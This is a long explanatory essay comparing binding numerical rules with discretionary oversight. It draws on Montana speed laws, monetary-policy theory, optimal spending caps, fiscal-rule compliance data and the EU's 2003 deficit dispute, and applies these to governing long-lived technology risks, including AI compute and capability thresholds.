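# Binding Rules and Discretionary Oversight in Governing Long-Lived Technology Risks

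## What separates a binding rule from discretionary oversight?

A public body that manages a risk can settle its decisions in advance or make them one at a time. A binding rule sets a limit or formula in advance that determines what must happen when a measured quantity reaches a stated value. One example is the European Union's ceiling on government deficits, 3 percent of gross domestic product. Discretion lets officials decide each case on its merits, as a medicines regulator does when it weighs the trial results for a new drug. Economists have debated the two approaches since the 1930s, mostly in monetary policy, and lawyers have a similar debate about how precise statutes should be.

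The debate over rules and discretion now extends to artificial intelligence. Some AI laws include a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Several AI developers have based their safety policies on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, such as giving substantial help in making a biological weapon. Both kinds of threshold are only a few years old, but governments have decades of experience with fixed limits and targets for public debt, inflation and bank capital, and the mixed results are instructive.

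### Six parts of a speed limit

Montana has tried both binding rules and discretionary oversight on its highways. Its speed law, which the Montana Legislature passed in this version as *HB 312* (2025), contains most of what a complete rule needs. The *measured quantity* is a vehicle's speed. The *limit* is 80 miles per hour on interstates outside the larger urban areas, 70 by day on most other highways, and 25 in an urban district. The *prescribed response* is a fine from a schedule, which on an interstate starts at $40 for the first ten miles per hour over the limit and reaches $200 at 31 over. The *enforcer* is the highway patrol, backed by the courts. Crossing the limit is the trigger, the measured event that sets off a rule's prescribed response.

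Two more parts of a rule deal with cases that the number fits badly. An *escape clause* suspends the rule under stated conditions. Montana Code Annotated's *Police vehicles and authorized emergency vehicles* (2023) lets the driver of a fire engine exceed the speed limit on the way to an alarm, without endangering life or property, but not on the way back. Rules for budgets or banks also need a *correction mechanism*, the steps a rule prescribes for returning to its limit after a breach or suspension. A fire engine only has to slow down, but a government that borrowed to get through a recession may need years to return to its limit.

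The *amendment procedure* governs changes to the number. Montana Code Annotated's *Establishment of special speed zones and temporary special reduced speed limits* (2026) lets the state's transportation commission alter the limit on a stretch of road after an engineering and traffic investigation finds it higher or lower than is reasonable or safe. Legislators can also change the figures, as they did in HB 312, which raised the daytime limit on some four-lane highways from 70 to 75 mph.

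A rule can have nearly all of these parts and still have little effect. When the federal government threatened to withhold highway money from states that would not enforce a national 55 mph speed limit, Montana complied but set the fine at $5, according to Montana Public Radio's *'I can't drive 55.' Why Montana's speed limits keep increasing* (2023). The state had a measured quantity, a limit and officers to enforce it, but almost no response to violations. The size of the fine is therefore a better guide to whether such a rule binds than the limit itself.

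Later in the 1990s, Montana law set no numerical speed limit but required motorists to drive in a careful and prudent manner, at a speed no greater than was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. In March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, on a dry road with hardly any traffic, and ticketed him. Two juries convicted Stanko, the second on appeal, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*, Trieweiler (1998) wrote for the court that an average motorist could not know at what speed driving became a crime. When the justices had asked the attorney general what speed would have been lawful at that spot, he had replied, "I cannot give you a number." About 190 officers were on the road, each applying a list of factors (traffic, brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's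 width, grade and surface, the view ahead), and the legislature had not specified how much each factor should count.

The officer did have grounds for the judgment, though. The road was narrow and had no shoulder, frost had broken it up in places, and hills and curves hid parts of it. A single statewide speed limit takes no account of those conditions. The court's reasoning also rests on what the state owes to people it punishes as criminals, so it does not carry over directly to an agency that licenses power stations. The same trade-off applies there, however. A numerical limit gives notice and treats drivers alike but ignores the particular road, while a general duty to drive with care takes account of the road but gives less notice and treats drivers less uniformly.

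Montana returned to a numerical speed limit after the ruling. Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* reported that the new interstate limit was 75 mph and that support for fixed limits had grown as deaths rose to 265 in 1997, the worst year since the early 1980s. One bad year is weak evidence that the lack of a numerical limit caused the deaths. The legislature kept the duty to use judgment below the limit, so current law still requires drivers to go slower when traffic, visibility, weather or the road calls for it.

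### The scale from rule to discretion

Montana's present law is therefore a mixture of rule and discretion, as are most institutions worth studying. At one end of the scale, the law fixes the action itself, as it would if a central bank had to expand the money supply by the same percentage every year. At the other end, officials choose both the goal and the means. In between, the law sets the goal and officials choose the means, as when a central bank must keep inflation near 2 percent but sets interest rates as it thinks best. An arrangement's place on the scale also depends on its escape clause and amendment procedure. For example, a strict formula that a minister can suspend by letter is close to discretion.

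The modern debate goes back to Henry Simons's *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936). Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, objected to legislatures that handed their powers to officials and set up "authorities instead of rules". He argued that businesses cannot plan when every venture is partly a bet on what the monetary authority will do next. He therefore wanted a definite monetary rule that would work mechanically once enacted and that the public would hold to almost as a matter of faith.

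Simons had trouble finding one. His first choice was to fix the total quantity of money, meaning currency plus checking deposits. This rule appealed to him because it specified the means as well as the end and needed hardly any judgment to run. But people can hoard money or spend it faster, so a constant quantity does not guarantee constant spending. They can also switch to substitutes. Simons pointed to savings accounts, and thought that earlier restrictions on bank notes had probably sped up the growth of checking accounts in the same way. Today we would call the quantity of money a poor proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of a risk that is hard to measure.

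So Simons fell back on a stable price index. He would have given the Treasury generous powers to reach this fixed goal: freedom to change the form of the public debt, some control over the timing of spending, and perhaps a limited power to alter tax rates. He disliked how much judgment this would take but still thought it "infinitely better than no system at all". Although Simons was the most famous early advocate of rules, his proposal was in practice near the middle of the scale between rules and discretion.

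Simons also made an exception for health authorities, which he wrote cannot work under narrow legislative prescriptions. He did not explain why, but one possible reason is that health officers have to respond to diseases nobody has described yet, whereas monetary policy has to let businesses plan around the price level for years ahead. Regulators of a new technology face both problems, because companies want to know what they may build and the hazard keeps changing.

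Later economists argued for both stricter and looser constraints on officials. *In Old Chicago* (2015) compares Simons's price-level rule with the one Milton Friedman proposed from the late 1950s, a constant growth rate for the money supply, which fixes the means again. In *Friedman and the Bernanke-Taylor Debate on Rules versus Constrained Discretion*, Dellas and Tavlas trace the argument from Chicago in the 1930s to a recent dispute involving Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. "Constrained discretion" is the middle position, in which officials use their judgment within a framework that commits them to a goal. In a separate paper, Dellas and Tavlas credit Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, writing in 1977, among those who gave the debate a rigorous theory. Its central idea is time inconsistency, which occurs when the plan that is best today will no longer look best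 to the same decision-maker when the time comes to carry it out.

### Ulysses and the rowers

Simons wanted rules so that other people could plan. A separate argument for rules starts from the decision-maker's own weakness. More options are normally no disadvantage, but people who expect to choose badly later may do better to give up that choice now, which is called precommitment. The standard example is Ulysses in the *Odyssey*. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and refuse any later order to untie him. A private resolution to stay calm would have been useless, so he relied on the rope and on a crew that could not hear the song.

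The philosopher and social scientist Jon Elster used this story to illustrate a theory of how and why people bind themselves. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he writes that people want protection from passion, changes in their own preferences and time inconsistency. They get it by removing an option, by making it harder or slower to take, or by keeping themselves ignorant that it exists. Most of these devices have a counterpart in government. A law that orders a regulator to close a failing bank removes the option of waiting, and a requirement for a two-thirds vote makes a limit harder and slower to change.

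Many writers have described constitutions in these terms. The chapter *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses with kings who instruct their judges to apply the established law even against the king's own later command. But Ulysses also constrained others, by stopping the rowers' ears with wax. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, Elster (2000) repeats a remark by his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, that people in politics only ever try to "bind others" and never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but has come to think it describes constitution-making better than the picture of a people tying its own hands.

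The correction changes what a defender of rules has to show. If Ulysses binds only himself, his own foresight is enough to justify doing so. But a parliament that fixes a limit for forty years mostly binds later parliaments, which may know more and want something else. Its members may also be protecting a policy they like from future voters who will not like it. A defender of a long-lived rule therefore needs a reason to think that later officials will face stronger pressure to make bad decisions than the officials who made the rule did.

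### What time does to both sides

Risks that last for decades often supply such a reason. If an official can relax a storage standard for hazardous waste, a company that would save money this year will press for the change. The containers may leak in fifty years, long after the official has left, and some of the people who will pay for the clean-up have not been born yet. Almost all the pressure therefore comes from one side, and the official can make the wrong decision without anyone being corrupt. A numerical limit set before the company asks gives the official a rule to cite in refusing.

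Long delays also make numerical limits hard to set and revise. Highway engineers can correct a speed limit because crashes are frequent and soon counted. When a harm takes decades to appear, regulators have little evidence for choosing a limit and hardly any for revising it. In the meantime, the technology may change so much that the measured quantity no longer tracks the danger. The people who write the first rule also know the least about what they are regulating. Discretion lets officials act on what they learn later, but this helps only if they do act on it and their successors remember it.

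One way discretionary oversight can fail is capture, in which an industry, through its own efforts, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. This definition follows one by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, which The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full. It is hard to apply because, as Carpenter concedes in ProMarket, the "public interest" is itself hard to define. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) add that critics allege capture much more readily than they prove it.

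Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to act on a problem it has seen. The classic case is that of the American savings institutions known as thrifts. *Forbearance for Troubled Institutions 1982-1986*, a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 445 thrifts that received forbearance while their capital was below the regulatory minimum of 3 percent. The regulator's argument for waiting was that high interest rates had caused the losses and that, because rates move in cycles, a fall would rescue many of the thrifts. It also lacked the insurance money to cover the losses from closing them.

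A numerical minimum existed throughout, but it did not force anyone to act. The regulator helped thrifts meet it on paper. According to GAO, the thrifts issued certificates to the government's insurance fund in exchange for the fund's notes, which raised their reported capital without changing their underlying condition. An enforcer that controls how compliance is measured can exercise a great deal of discretion under what looks like a rule.

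### The institutions to compare

Fiscal rules come closest to the case of Ulysses, since a government that caps its own borrowing restrains itself on behalf of future taxpayers and often has to enforce the cap itself. Central banks show how a fixed goal works when officials choose the means. Funds that must collect or pay by formula for decades have the time horizon that matters for technology, which is long enough for the forecasts behind a formula to go wrong. Regulators with wide discretion provide the evidence on capture.

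Comparing U.S. bank supervision before and after a 1991 law gives direct evidence on whether a trigger makes officials act sooner. Congress passed the law after the thrift losses, and *Economic Commentary* (1992), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, explains that it forces regulators to intervene earlier in troubled banks and to close nonviable ones promptly. The thresholds in AI laws and in developers' safety policies have the shortest record of all. They apply to a technology that changes faster than banking or public finance, and the company that writes a safety policy usually also measures whether it has reached the policy's limits.

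## When does it pay to give up discretion?

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) made the main economic argument for rules. They showed that a policymaker can do worse with discretion than without it, even if the policymaker shares the public's goals, never changes them and knows how the economy works. This is because households and companies act today on what they expect officials to do tomorrow, and officials who decide case by case can credibly promise only what will look best when the time comes.

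### Building on a flood plain

Their simplest example is a flood plain where nobody ought to live, because protecting the houses would cost more than living there is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that living there is worth 60 to the settlers, levees cost the government 100, and floods would do 150 of damage without levees. Once the houses are up, the government will build the levees, because spending 100 prevents 150 of damage. The settlers can foresee this, so they move in. They gain 60, the public pays 100, and the country ends up 40 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

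If the government could bind itself never to build levees, the settlers would stay away, because the damage of 150 would exceed their benefit of 60, and no houses would flood. A law against building on the plain would also work, with the advantage that officials would never have to face flooded families.

Discretion can lead to a worse outcome even when nobody makes a mistake. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the choice in each period is the best one available, given what people have already done and given that officials will choose in the same way later. Such a policy ignores how people's expectations of it affected their earlier decisions, because they have already made those decisions when officials choose. That omission is harmless only if those decisions do not depend on the policy people expect, or if they do not affect welfare. For example, whether a volcano erupts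 does not depend on the evacuation policy people expect, so officials lose nothing by waiting to see if it does. But people's decisions about whether to build on its slopes can depend on that policy.

Officials in the flood plain example end up too generous, but the same logic can make them too harsh. Once an inventor has a working product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would not bother to invent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) works through a similar case, a tax on savings. A government that can reset its tax rates after people have saved will take all the income from capital, since the savings can no longer shrink in response. People who foresee this save nothing, and the government has to raise all its revenue from wages. Kydland and Prescott suspected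 that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment because they expected price controls. A company deciding whether to build an expensive plant under a new safety regime could reasonably fear that regulators will be too harsh once the plant is built, or count on them to be too generous.

Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) recommended a simple rule, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from it, and a slow procedure for changing it in all but emergencies. The paper suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. It did not explain how officials should recognize an emergency.

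### How much bias, how large the shocks?

Nothing unpredictable happens in the flood plain example, so officials lose nothing by following a rule. To weigh rules against discretion, a model must include both a temptation and something unpredictable for officials to respond to. The standard model comes from monetary policy. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1983) developed an example of Kydland and Prescott's into an explanation of why inflation was so high. Surprise inflation reduces unemployment for a while, and a government may want that because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment too low. But the public understands the temptation and comes to expect the inflation, which then persists without reducing unemployment.

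A common version of the model uses two equations:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

y = π − πᵉ + ε

Here L is the loss the policymaker wants to keep small, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation the public expects. Output, y, is measured from its normal level. The policymaker wants it to be k above normal, where k is the policymaker's bias, and puts weight λ on output relative to inflation. The shock ε averages zero and has variance σ². The policymaker sees it before acting, but the public has to form its expectations first.

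Under discretion, the policymaker takes πᵉ as given and chooses the inflation rate at which a little more would do as much harm as good. Setting the derivative of L to zero gives π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0, or

π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ).

The public can do this calculation too. Since ε averages zero, expected inflation must satisfy πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), and the only solution is πᵉ = λk. Trying to push output up by k therefore raises average inflation to λk but leaves average output at its normal level.

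Discretion does have one benefit. Putting πᵉ = λk back into the equations gives y = ε/(1 + λ), so the policymaker absorbs part of every shock. Under a fixed rule of π = 0, average inflation disappears but output takes the whole shock, y = ε. The expected losses are:

- fixed rule: ½λk² + ½λσ²
- discretion: ½λ(1 + λ)k² + ½λσ²/(1 + λ)

The bias term is larger under discretion, and the shock term is larger under the rule. Subtracting one line from the other shows that discretion is better only when σ² exceeds (1 + λ)k². The table sets λ = k = 1, so the two are equally good at a variance of 2. The last column covers a third arrangement, a rule that prescribes a response to each shock in advance.

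| Variance of shocks, σ² | Loss under fixed rule | Loss under discretion | Loss under a rule that responds to shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The variance needed to justify discretion rises with the square of the bias, k, so doubling the bias quadruples the required variance. It may be worth giving a regulator under moderate pressure from industry discretion over a volatile problem, but if that pressure doubled, the problem would have to be far more volatile to justify discretion.

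The rule in the last column does better than both alternatives whenever there are shocks. It sets π = −λε/(1 + λ), which is the response a policymaker with discretion would make, minus the average inflation. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses floods as an example. A fixed rule might forbid flood relief in all circumstances, whereas a responsive rule would prescribe different actions in different circumstances. The case for discretion therefore depends on shocks that nobody can describe well enough in advance to put into a rule. Kocherlakota (2016) finds that discretion is better for a central bank if the bank's inflation bias is small enough compared with the shocks a rule cannot cover. Other remedies, such as Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker and Walsh's incentive contracts, leave officials their discretion but change their objectives.

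A good reputation can partly replace a binding rule. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, suppose that after a policymaker breaks a promise, the public expects the worst for one period and then trusts the policymaker again. In their example, the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation equals the later loss, but the loss counts for less because it comes a period later. The public therefore doesn't believe a promise of zero. Solving their example shows that the lowest rate it can believe is the discretionary rate multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight the policymaker puts on the next period. With q at 0.9 this is about 5 percent of the discretionary rate, and with q at 0.5 it is a third. Reputation works this way only if officials are patient and the public notices broken promises quickly. If the harm from a lax safety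 decision takes forty years to appear, reputation will do little to discipline the official who made it.

### Why a cap can beat both

One compromise between a fixed rule and full discretion is to let officials choose freely up to a limit. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked when this is the best possible arrangement. Their main case is a person who wants to save but is tempted to spend, for whom the limit is a minimum level of saving. They show that the results also apply to a government that values its own spending more than citizens do, in which case the limit is a maximum level of spending.

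In this model, only the official can observe θ, the current need for spending, so whoever writes the rule can only decide which levels of spending to allow. The official also values the future at only a fraction β of its true worth, and so spends as much as an unbiased official would if the need were θ/β. With β at 0.8, an official facing a need of 1 spends as though it were 1.25.

The best rule always includes a ceiling that binds in the cases of greatest need. Suppose needs never exceed 1.5. A request that only a need of 1.6 could justify must then be exaggerated, so refusing it does no harm. The best ceiling is lower than the amount a need of 1.5 would justify, because stopping many inflated requests is worth refusing some honest ones. Under Amador and colleagues' conditions, the best ceiling allows the right amount of spending for the average need among the cases it binds.

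If needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and β is 0.8, the ceiling starts to bind at a true need of 1, so half of all cases hit it. The ceiling equals the right level of spending for the average need in that half, which is 1.25. Officials whose need is below 1 still overspend by the usual margin, because the rule leaves them free to adjust to circumstances. With a milder bias, β at 0.9, the ceiling binds in only about 27 percent of cases. With β at 0.5, it binds in all of them, which leaves officials no discretion.

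A ceiling with complete freedom below it is the best rule only if the probability of needs does not fall too steeply as they grow towards the ceiling. Otherwise, the rule can do better by also forbidding a band of middling amounts, so that officials have to choose between clearly modest and clearly large spending. If the bias is weak, though, nearly every distribution of needs meets the condition. This is a fairly strong defence of the plain numerical limits that legislatures write, which can look crude next to what a theorist might design.

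Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe found much the same for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005). In their model, the central bank has private information about the economy and is tempted to create surprise inflation, and the best arrangement is a legislated cap on inflation. The bank's discretion below the cap should shrink as the temptation grows relative to the value of its information, and should disappear in severe enough cases. Both papers give a reason to limit officials' choices only in the dangerous direction. For a hazardous technology, this would mean setting a maximum level of exposure and leaving regulators free to demand less.

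### Shocks that last and penalties that fall short

These results assume that each period's need is independent of the last. That is unrealistic for public budgets, since wars and recessions usually continue from one fiscal year to the next, and equally unrealistic for most technological risks. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, therefore studied a government whose need each year is either high or low and tends to persist.

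Suppose a government's spending needs tend to persist from year to year. If it spends heavily this year, the best rule written at the outset gives it limits that are too loose next year. This deters a government with low needs from pretending that they are high, because its needs will probably still be low next year, when loose limits would let it waste money. A government with high needs minds less, because it will probably have some use for the extra room. A run of years with high needs erodes discipline, but one year of low needs restores it. In the long run, the rule can drive a government to the maximum debt it can carry.

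Governments will also not want to apply such a rule when the time comes. A loose limit for next year is useful only as a threat, and once that year arrives it is a bad limit. Halac and Yared find that if each government can rewrite the rule before its own year begins, its best option is a plain debt limit that depends on current debt and the previous year's need. This seems the more useful result for long-lived risks. It favours a limit that officials reset using the latest known conditions, before they know the next case, over an elaborate scheme of future concessions that a later legislature would repeal.

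The analysis above also treats the caps as unbreakable. How well a real limit holds depends on the penalty for breaking it, as Montana's $5 speeding fine showed. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022), the government is free to break its limit but faces a penalty if it does. The penalty has a maximum size, and it hurts society as well as the government, as when lenders charge a country higher interest after it breaks its deficit limit.

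Under a condition on the distribution of shocks, the best rule is still a cap, but a looser one if penalties are too weak to hold the government to the ideal level. Any breach brings the largest penalty available. Small penalties for small breaches might seem fairer, but every penalty here destroys something of value, and society gets more discipline for that cost by keeping the full penalty for crossing one line. (Montana's graduated fines do not contradict this, because a fine moves money from the driver to the state without destroying it.)

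Halac and Yared find that it can make sense to design a limit expecting officials to break it, but only if penalties are weak and very large shocks are fairly unlikely. Society then sets a tighter limit that works most of the time and accepts an occasional breach, with its penalty, in a real emergency. If large shocks are common, the breaches and penalties do too much harm, and a looser limit that the government always respects is better. A breach alone is therefore poor evidence that a rule has failed. Harsher penalties allow a tighter limit and also make breaches rarer, so a legislature that strengthens enforcement should usually tighten the limit too. Where an outside body can verify an emergency at reasonable cost, an escape clause may replace the tolerated breach.

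### How often the rule will apply

These models leave out the costs of writing the rule and of making the decisions. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, focused on those costs in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In law, a standard is a general requirement, such as "drive with care", whose content a court or an official settles after people have acted. A rule settles the content before they act. Rules cost more to write, because someone has to do the research and decide exactly what to require. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess how an official will interpret them, and the official then has to make that decision.

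The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question will come up. A rule that costs an extra $2 million to prepare and saves $20,000 each time it applies recovers that cost after 100 cases. Speed limits easily recover theirs because drivers and officers use them every day. A hazard that might arise three times in a century would justify a rule only if the saving per case were enormous or if one number could cover many similar cases.

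Applying Kaplow's reasoning to catastrophic risks takes some care, because what matters is how often decisions are made, not how often disasters happen. Reactor accidents are rare, but a nuclear regulator makes thousands of routine decisions about welds, valves and shift lengths, and can sensibly write rules for them. A decision about an unfamiliar reactor design may come up only once. People also use rules to plan, before any official applies them. If dozens of companies need to know this year what they may build, a rule saves each of them from guessing, even if no case ever reaches a regulator.

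### Where rare hazards break the assumptions

The assumption that the rule-maker knows the distribution of shocks fits rare technology hazards worst. The bias-and-variance condition depends on σ², the best spending ceiling depends on the average need above it, and the case for tolerating breaches depends on how likely the largest shocks are. Nobody has the records to estimate any of these for a technology that is a few years old.

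The missing information can reverse the answer. In a footnote, Amador and colleagues consider needs with no upper bound that follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a need greater than x is proportional to x raised to the power −α. A smaller α means more frequent extremes. With β at 0.8, the critical value of α is 5. If α is 6, the average need above any given level is 1.2 times that level. An official whose need is at that level spends as though it were 1.25 times as large, which is too much even for the average need above it, so the best rule removes discretion altogether. If α is 4, the average need above any level is 1.33 times that level. Any ceiling would then hold spending below the average need in the cases where it binds, so full discretion is best. Regulators need many observations of extreme events to tell an α of 4 from an α of 6, but for a new hazard they lack those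 observations and hope such events never happen.

One way around this is to compare the arrangements by their worst-case loss instead of their average loss. Kocherlakota also applies this test and reaches a similar conclusion, that discretion is better if the bias is small enough relative to the shocks. In the two-equation model above, discretion has the smaller worst-case loss if the largest possible shock is bigger than k√(1 + λ), which is about 1.41 when λ and k are both 1. To use this test, someone has to specify the largest possible shock instead of the variance. Both are unknown, but the maximum may be easier to argue about.

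Deep uncertainty, where the variance of the shocks might be huge, favours discretion only if officials can see enough of each shock before they act. In the model, they see each shock clearly. If they can instead see only part of it in time, and that part accounts for a share ρ of the variance, discretion is better than the fixed rule only if ρσ² exceeds (1 + λ)k². With a variance of 4 and λ = k = 1, officials must be able to see more than half of the variance. If they can see none of it, the fixed rule is better however large the shocks are, because discretion still brings the loss from the bias and officials have nothing to respond to. Hazards that build up unseen for decades are close to that case. Spending on monitoring can therefore strengthen the argument for discretion.

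The loss function also fits technology risks poorly. It assumes that a shock passes, so each year starts afresh and good years can offset bad ones. That is reasonable for inflation, but an accident that leaves land uninhabitable, or releases an organism that nobody can recall, affects every later year, and good years cannot make up for it. The formula also counts inflation above and below zero as equally bad, whereas a safety limit that is somewhat too strict usually costs money and one that is too loose may cause harm that money cannot undo. This asymmetry is a reason to set a cap on the strict side. It is much less help in deciding whether officials should be able to lift the cap, since a cap in the wrong place can also block the emergency measure that would have contained the damage.

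## Do fiscal rules hold governments to their limits?

Public budgets are a good test of binding rules because so many governments have adopted fiscal rules, which are lasting numerical limits on broad budget totals such as the national debt or the yearly deficit. Governments have found these limits much harder to keep to than to adopt. By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule, more than twice as many as in 2000, according to *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025).

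### Four things to limit

A *debt rule* caps what the government owes, usually as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). A *budget balance rule* caps the yearly deficit, an *expenditure rule* caps spending or its growth, and a *revenue rule* sets a floor or ceiling for government receipts. Debt and budget balance rules are the most common. Countries with fiscal rules have an average of 2.8 rules each.

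All the rules except the revenue rule are proxies for much the same danger, that a government will borrow more than later taxpayers can comfortably repay, but a government can meet one rule while breaking another. A hypothetical country with a GDP of 1,000, revenue of 400, spending of 420 and debt of 700 has a deficit of 2 percent of GDP, which is within the European Union's 3 percent ceiling, but its debt is over the EU's 60 percent limit. If a recession cuts GDP to 950 and revenue to 380, the deficit rises to 4.2 percent and breaks the ceiling, although the government has changed nothing. The government would still meet a spending cap of 420. It would also meet that cap if it cut taxes and borrowed the difference, which is the main gap in expenditure rules.

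Many countries allow for recessions by limiting the *structural* balance, an estimate of what the balance would be at normal output. The invented country would pass, because at a normal GDP of 1,000 its deficit is still 20. But nobody can observe normal output. If forecasters decide that 950 is the new normal, the structural deficit is 4.2 percent and the government has to cut it. Alonso and colleagues point out that there is no generally accepted way to make this adjustment, and that those who make it tend to treat good news as permanent and bad news as temporary. Measuring the structural balance therefore requires some of the judgment that the limit was supposed to remove.

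### How often governments comply

In 2009–2019, about 60 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of emerging and developing ones exceeded their debt limits. About 20 percent of advanced economies and 40 percent of emerging and developing ones exceeded their deficit limits. An IMF summary gives the same percentages for 2014–2019. In 2020, when the pandemic began, more than 80 percent of countries with a budget balance rule ran deficits above its limit, many of them legally, under escape clauses. Five years later, about 40 percent of advanced economies and 60 percent of emerging and developing ones were still over their deficit limits, typically by 2 to 2.5 percent of GDP.

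Overshoots also last. Alonso and colleagues estimate that when a country is above its deficit limit, 58 percent of the gap between its overshoot and its own long-run average remains a year later. A typical gap of 1.9 percent of GDP therefore takes four or five years to close. For debt, 87 percent of the gap remains after one year and about a quarter after ten. Deficits do return to their average faster from above the limit than from below it. This is consistent with a breach creating some pressure to correct it, but nervous lenders could produce the same pattern without any rule.

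Governments also change the limits. More than two thirds of the countries with fiscal rules revised at least one of them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half of the sample loosened their targets. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union gave its members five more years, until 2035, to bring debt down to 60 percent of GDP. Costa Rica excluded some items from its rules. Changes like these can improve a country's compliance record without reducing its borrowing.

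Much therefore depends on what counts as a breach. Alonso and colleagues use three measures:

- The simplest compares each year's debt or deficit with the limit.
- A second does the same but counts a country as compliant whenever it has suspended the rule.
- A third relies on the judgment of national authorities or of the IMF staff who follow the country.

The measures differ most for debt, because many advanced economies treat their debt limit as a goal for some future year, so a country can be far above the limit and still count as compliant. Some rules also leave out public investment or certain public bodies, so economists have to match them to the nearest available statistic. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (2025), an IMF staff note based on the same data, puts average compliance at about 60 percent.

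Even a purely numerical compliance score depends on which test is used. The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* sets legal arguments aside and checks EU countries' figures against the rules. Until 2024, a country with debt above 60 percent of GDP passed if the excess had shrunk by an average of a twentieth a year over three years. From 2025, a country with debt above 90 percent passes if its debt ratio falls by at least one percentage point in the year. A country with debt at 100 percent of GDP, falling by 1.5 points a year, would have failed the old test, which required about 2 points, but passes the new one.

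### Do the rules cause the restraint?

Perfect compliance would not prove that a rule had changed anything. Voters who dislike public debt may elect thrifty governments and also support strict rules, in which case the thrift explains the rule, a problem called reverse causation. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) pooled 30 studies from the previous decade to see how much this matters. Taken at face value, the studies show that rules restrain budgets. But the results depend on whether a study explicitly addresses reverse causation, and there are signs of publication bias, meaning that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. When both problems were considered, the effect was no longer statistically significant at the usual levels. Rules may still have a modest effect, but these studies cannot reliably distinguish it from none.

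A later survey by Eichengreen and Gupta, in *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*, is somewhat more favourable. Most of the research it covers links rules to better budget balances, lower debt and more accurate forecasts. Among the exceptions, a 2020 study by Caselli and Reynaud found no significant effect on the budget balance overall but some sign of one for well-designed rules. Other studies find that rules help where public institutions are strong, or that they help only where fiscal data are good.

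Alonso and colleagues also scored rules on their legal basis, monitoring, enforcement and flexibility. Higher scores are associated with smaller overshoots in advanced economies, but the link is not statistically significant in the other countries. These findings do not rule out reverse causation, since a government that manages its money well may also write good rules. Individual cases show what happened when a limit became inconvenient, though they cannot settle the direction of causation either.

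### The ministers who judged each other

The EU's Stability and Growth Pact, which dates from 1997, sets out how to enforce the 3 percent ceiling on deficits. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, note that the Pact was mainly a German initiative. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first reports on a country's deficit. The Council, made up of national ministers, then decides whether the deficit is excessive and, if so, recommends measures with a deadline. If the country does not act, the Council can give it formal notice and then impose sanctions, starting with an interest-free deposit that becomes a fine if the deficit persists for two more years.

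The Council found excessive deficits in Germany in January 2003 and in France that June. By November, the Commission had concluded that France had not taken effective action and that Germany's measures were inadequate. It asked the Council to give both countries notice, the last step before sanctions. Neither country could vote on its own notice, but each could vote on the other's. On 25 November, the proposals failed to get the required two-thirds majority. Dutzler and Hable attribute this to mutual support among governments that had broken the deficit limit or expected to.

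The ministers instead put the procedures on hold and adopted their own conclusions. They asked France to cut its deficit by 0.8 percent of GDP in 2004, rather than the 1 percent the Commission had wanted, and Germany by 0.6 percent rather than 0.8. Like the Commission, they gave both countries until 2005 to bring their deficits below 3 percent. The dispute over the cuts was therefore small, and Dutzler and Hable conclude that the ministers mainly wanted to avoid moving closer to sanctions.

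The Commission took the Council to court and won only in part. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), the European Court of Justice annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council could not suspend the procedure on terms of its own making. But where a vote had failed to reach a majority, there was no decision to annul, and the court could not supply the missing votes. The Independent quoted the German finance minister, Hans Eichel, as saying that the ruling confirmed ministers' "leeway to apply the rules". In December 2004, the European Commission (2004) decided that both countries were on track and that no further steps were needed.

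The Pact provided for a serious penalty, unlike Montana's $5 speeding fine, but the governments that voted on whether to impose it might one day have to pay it themselves. The Council was again reluctant to penalize members in 2016, when it found that Spain and Portugal had failed to act on their deficits but set both fines at zero.

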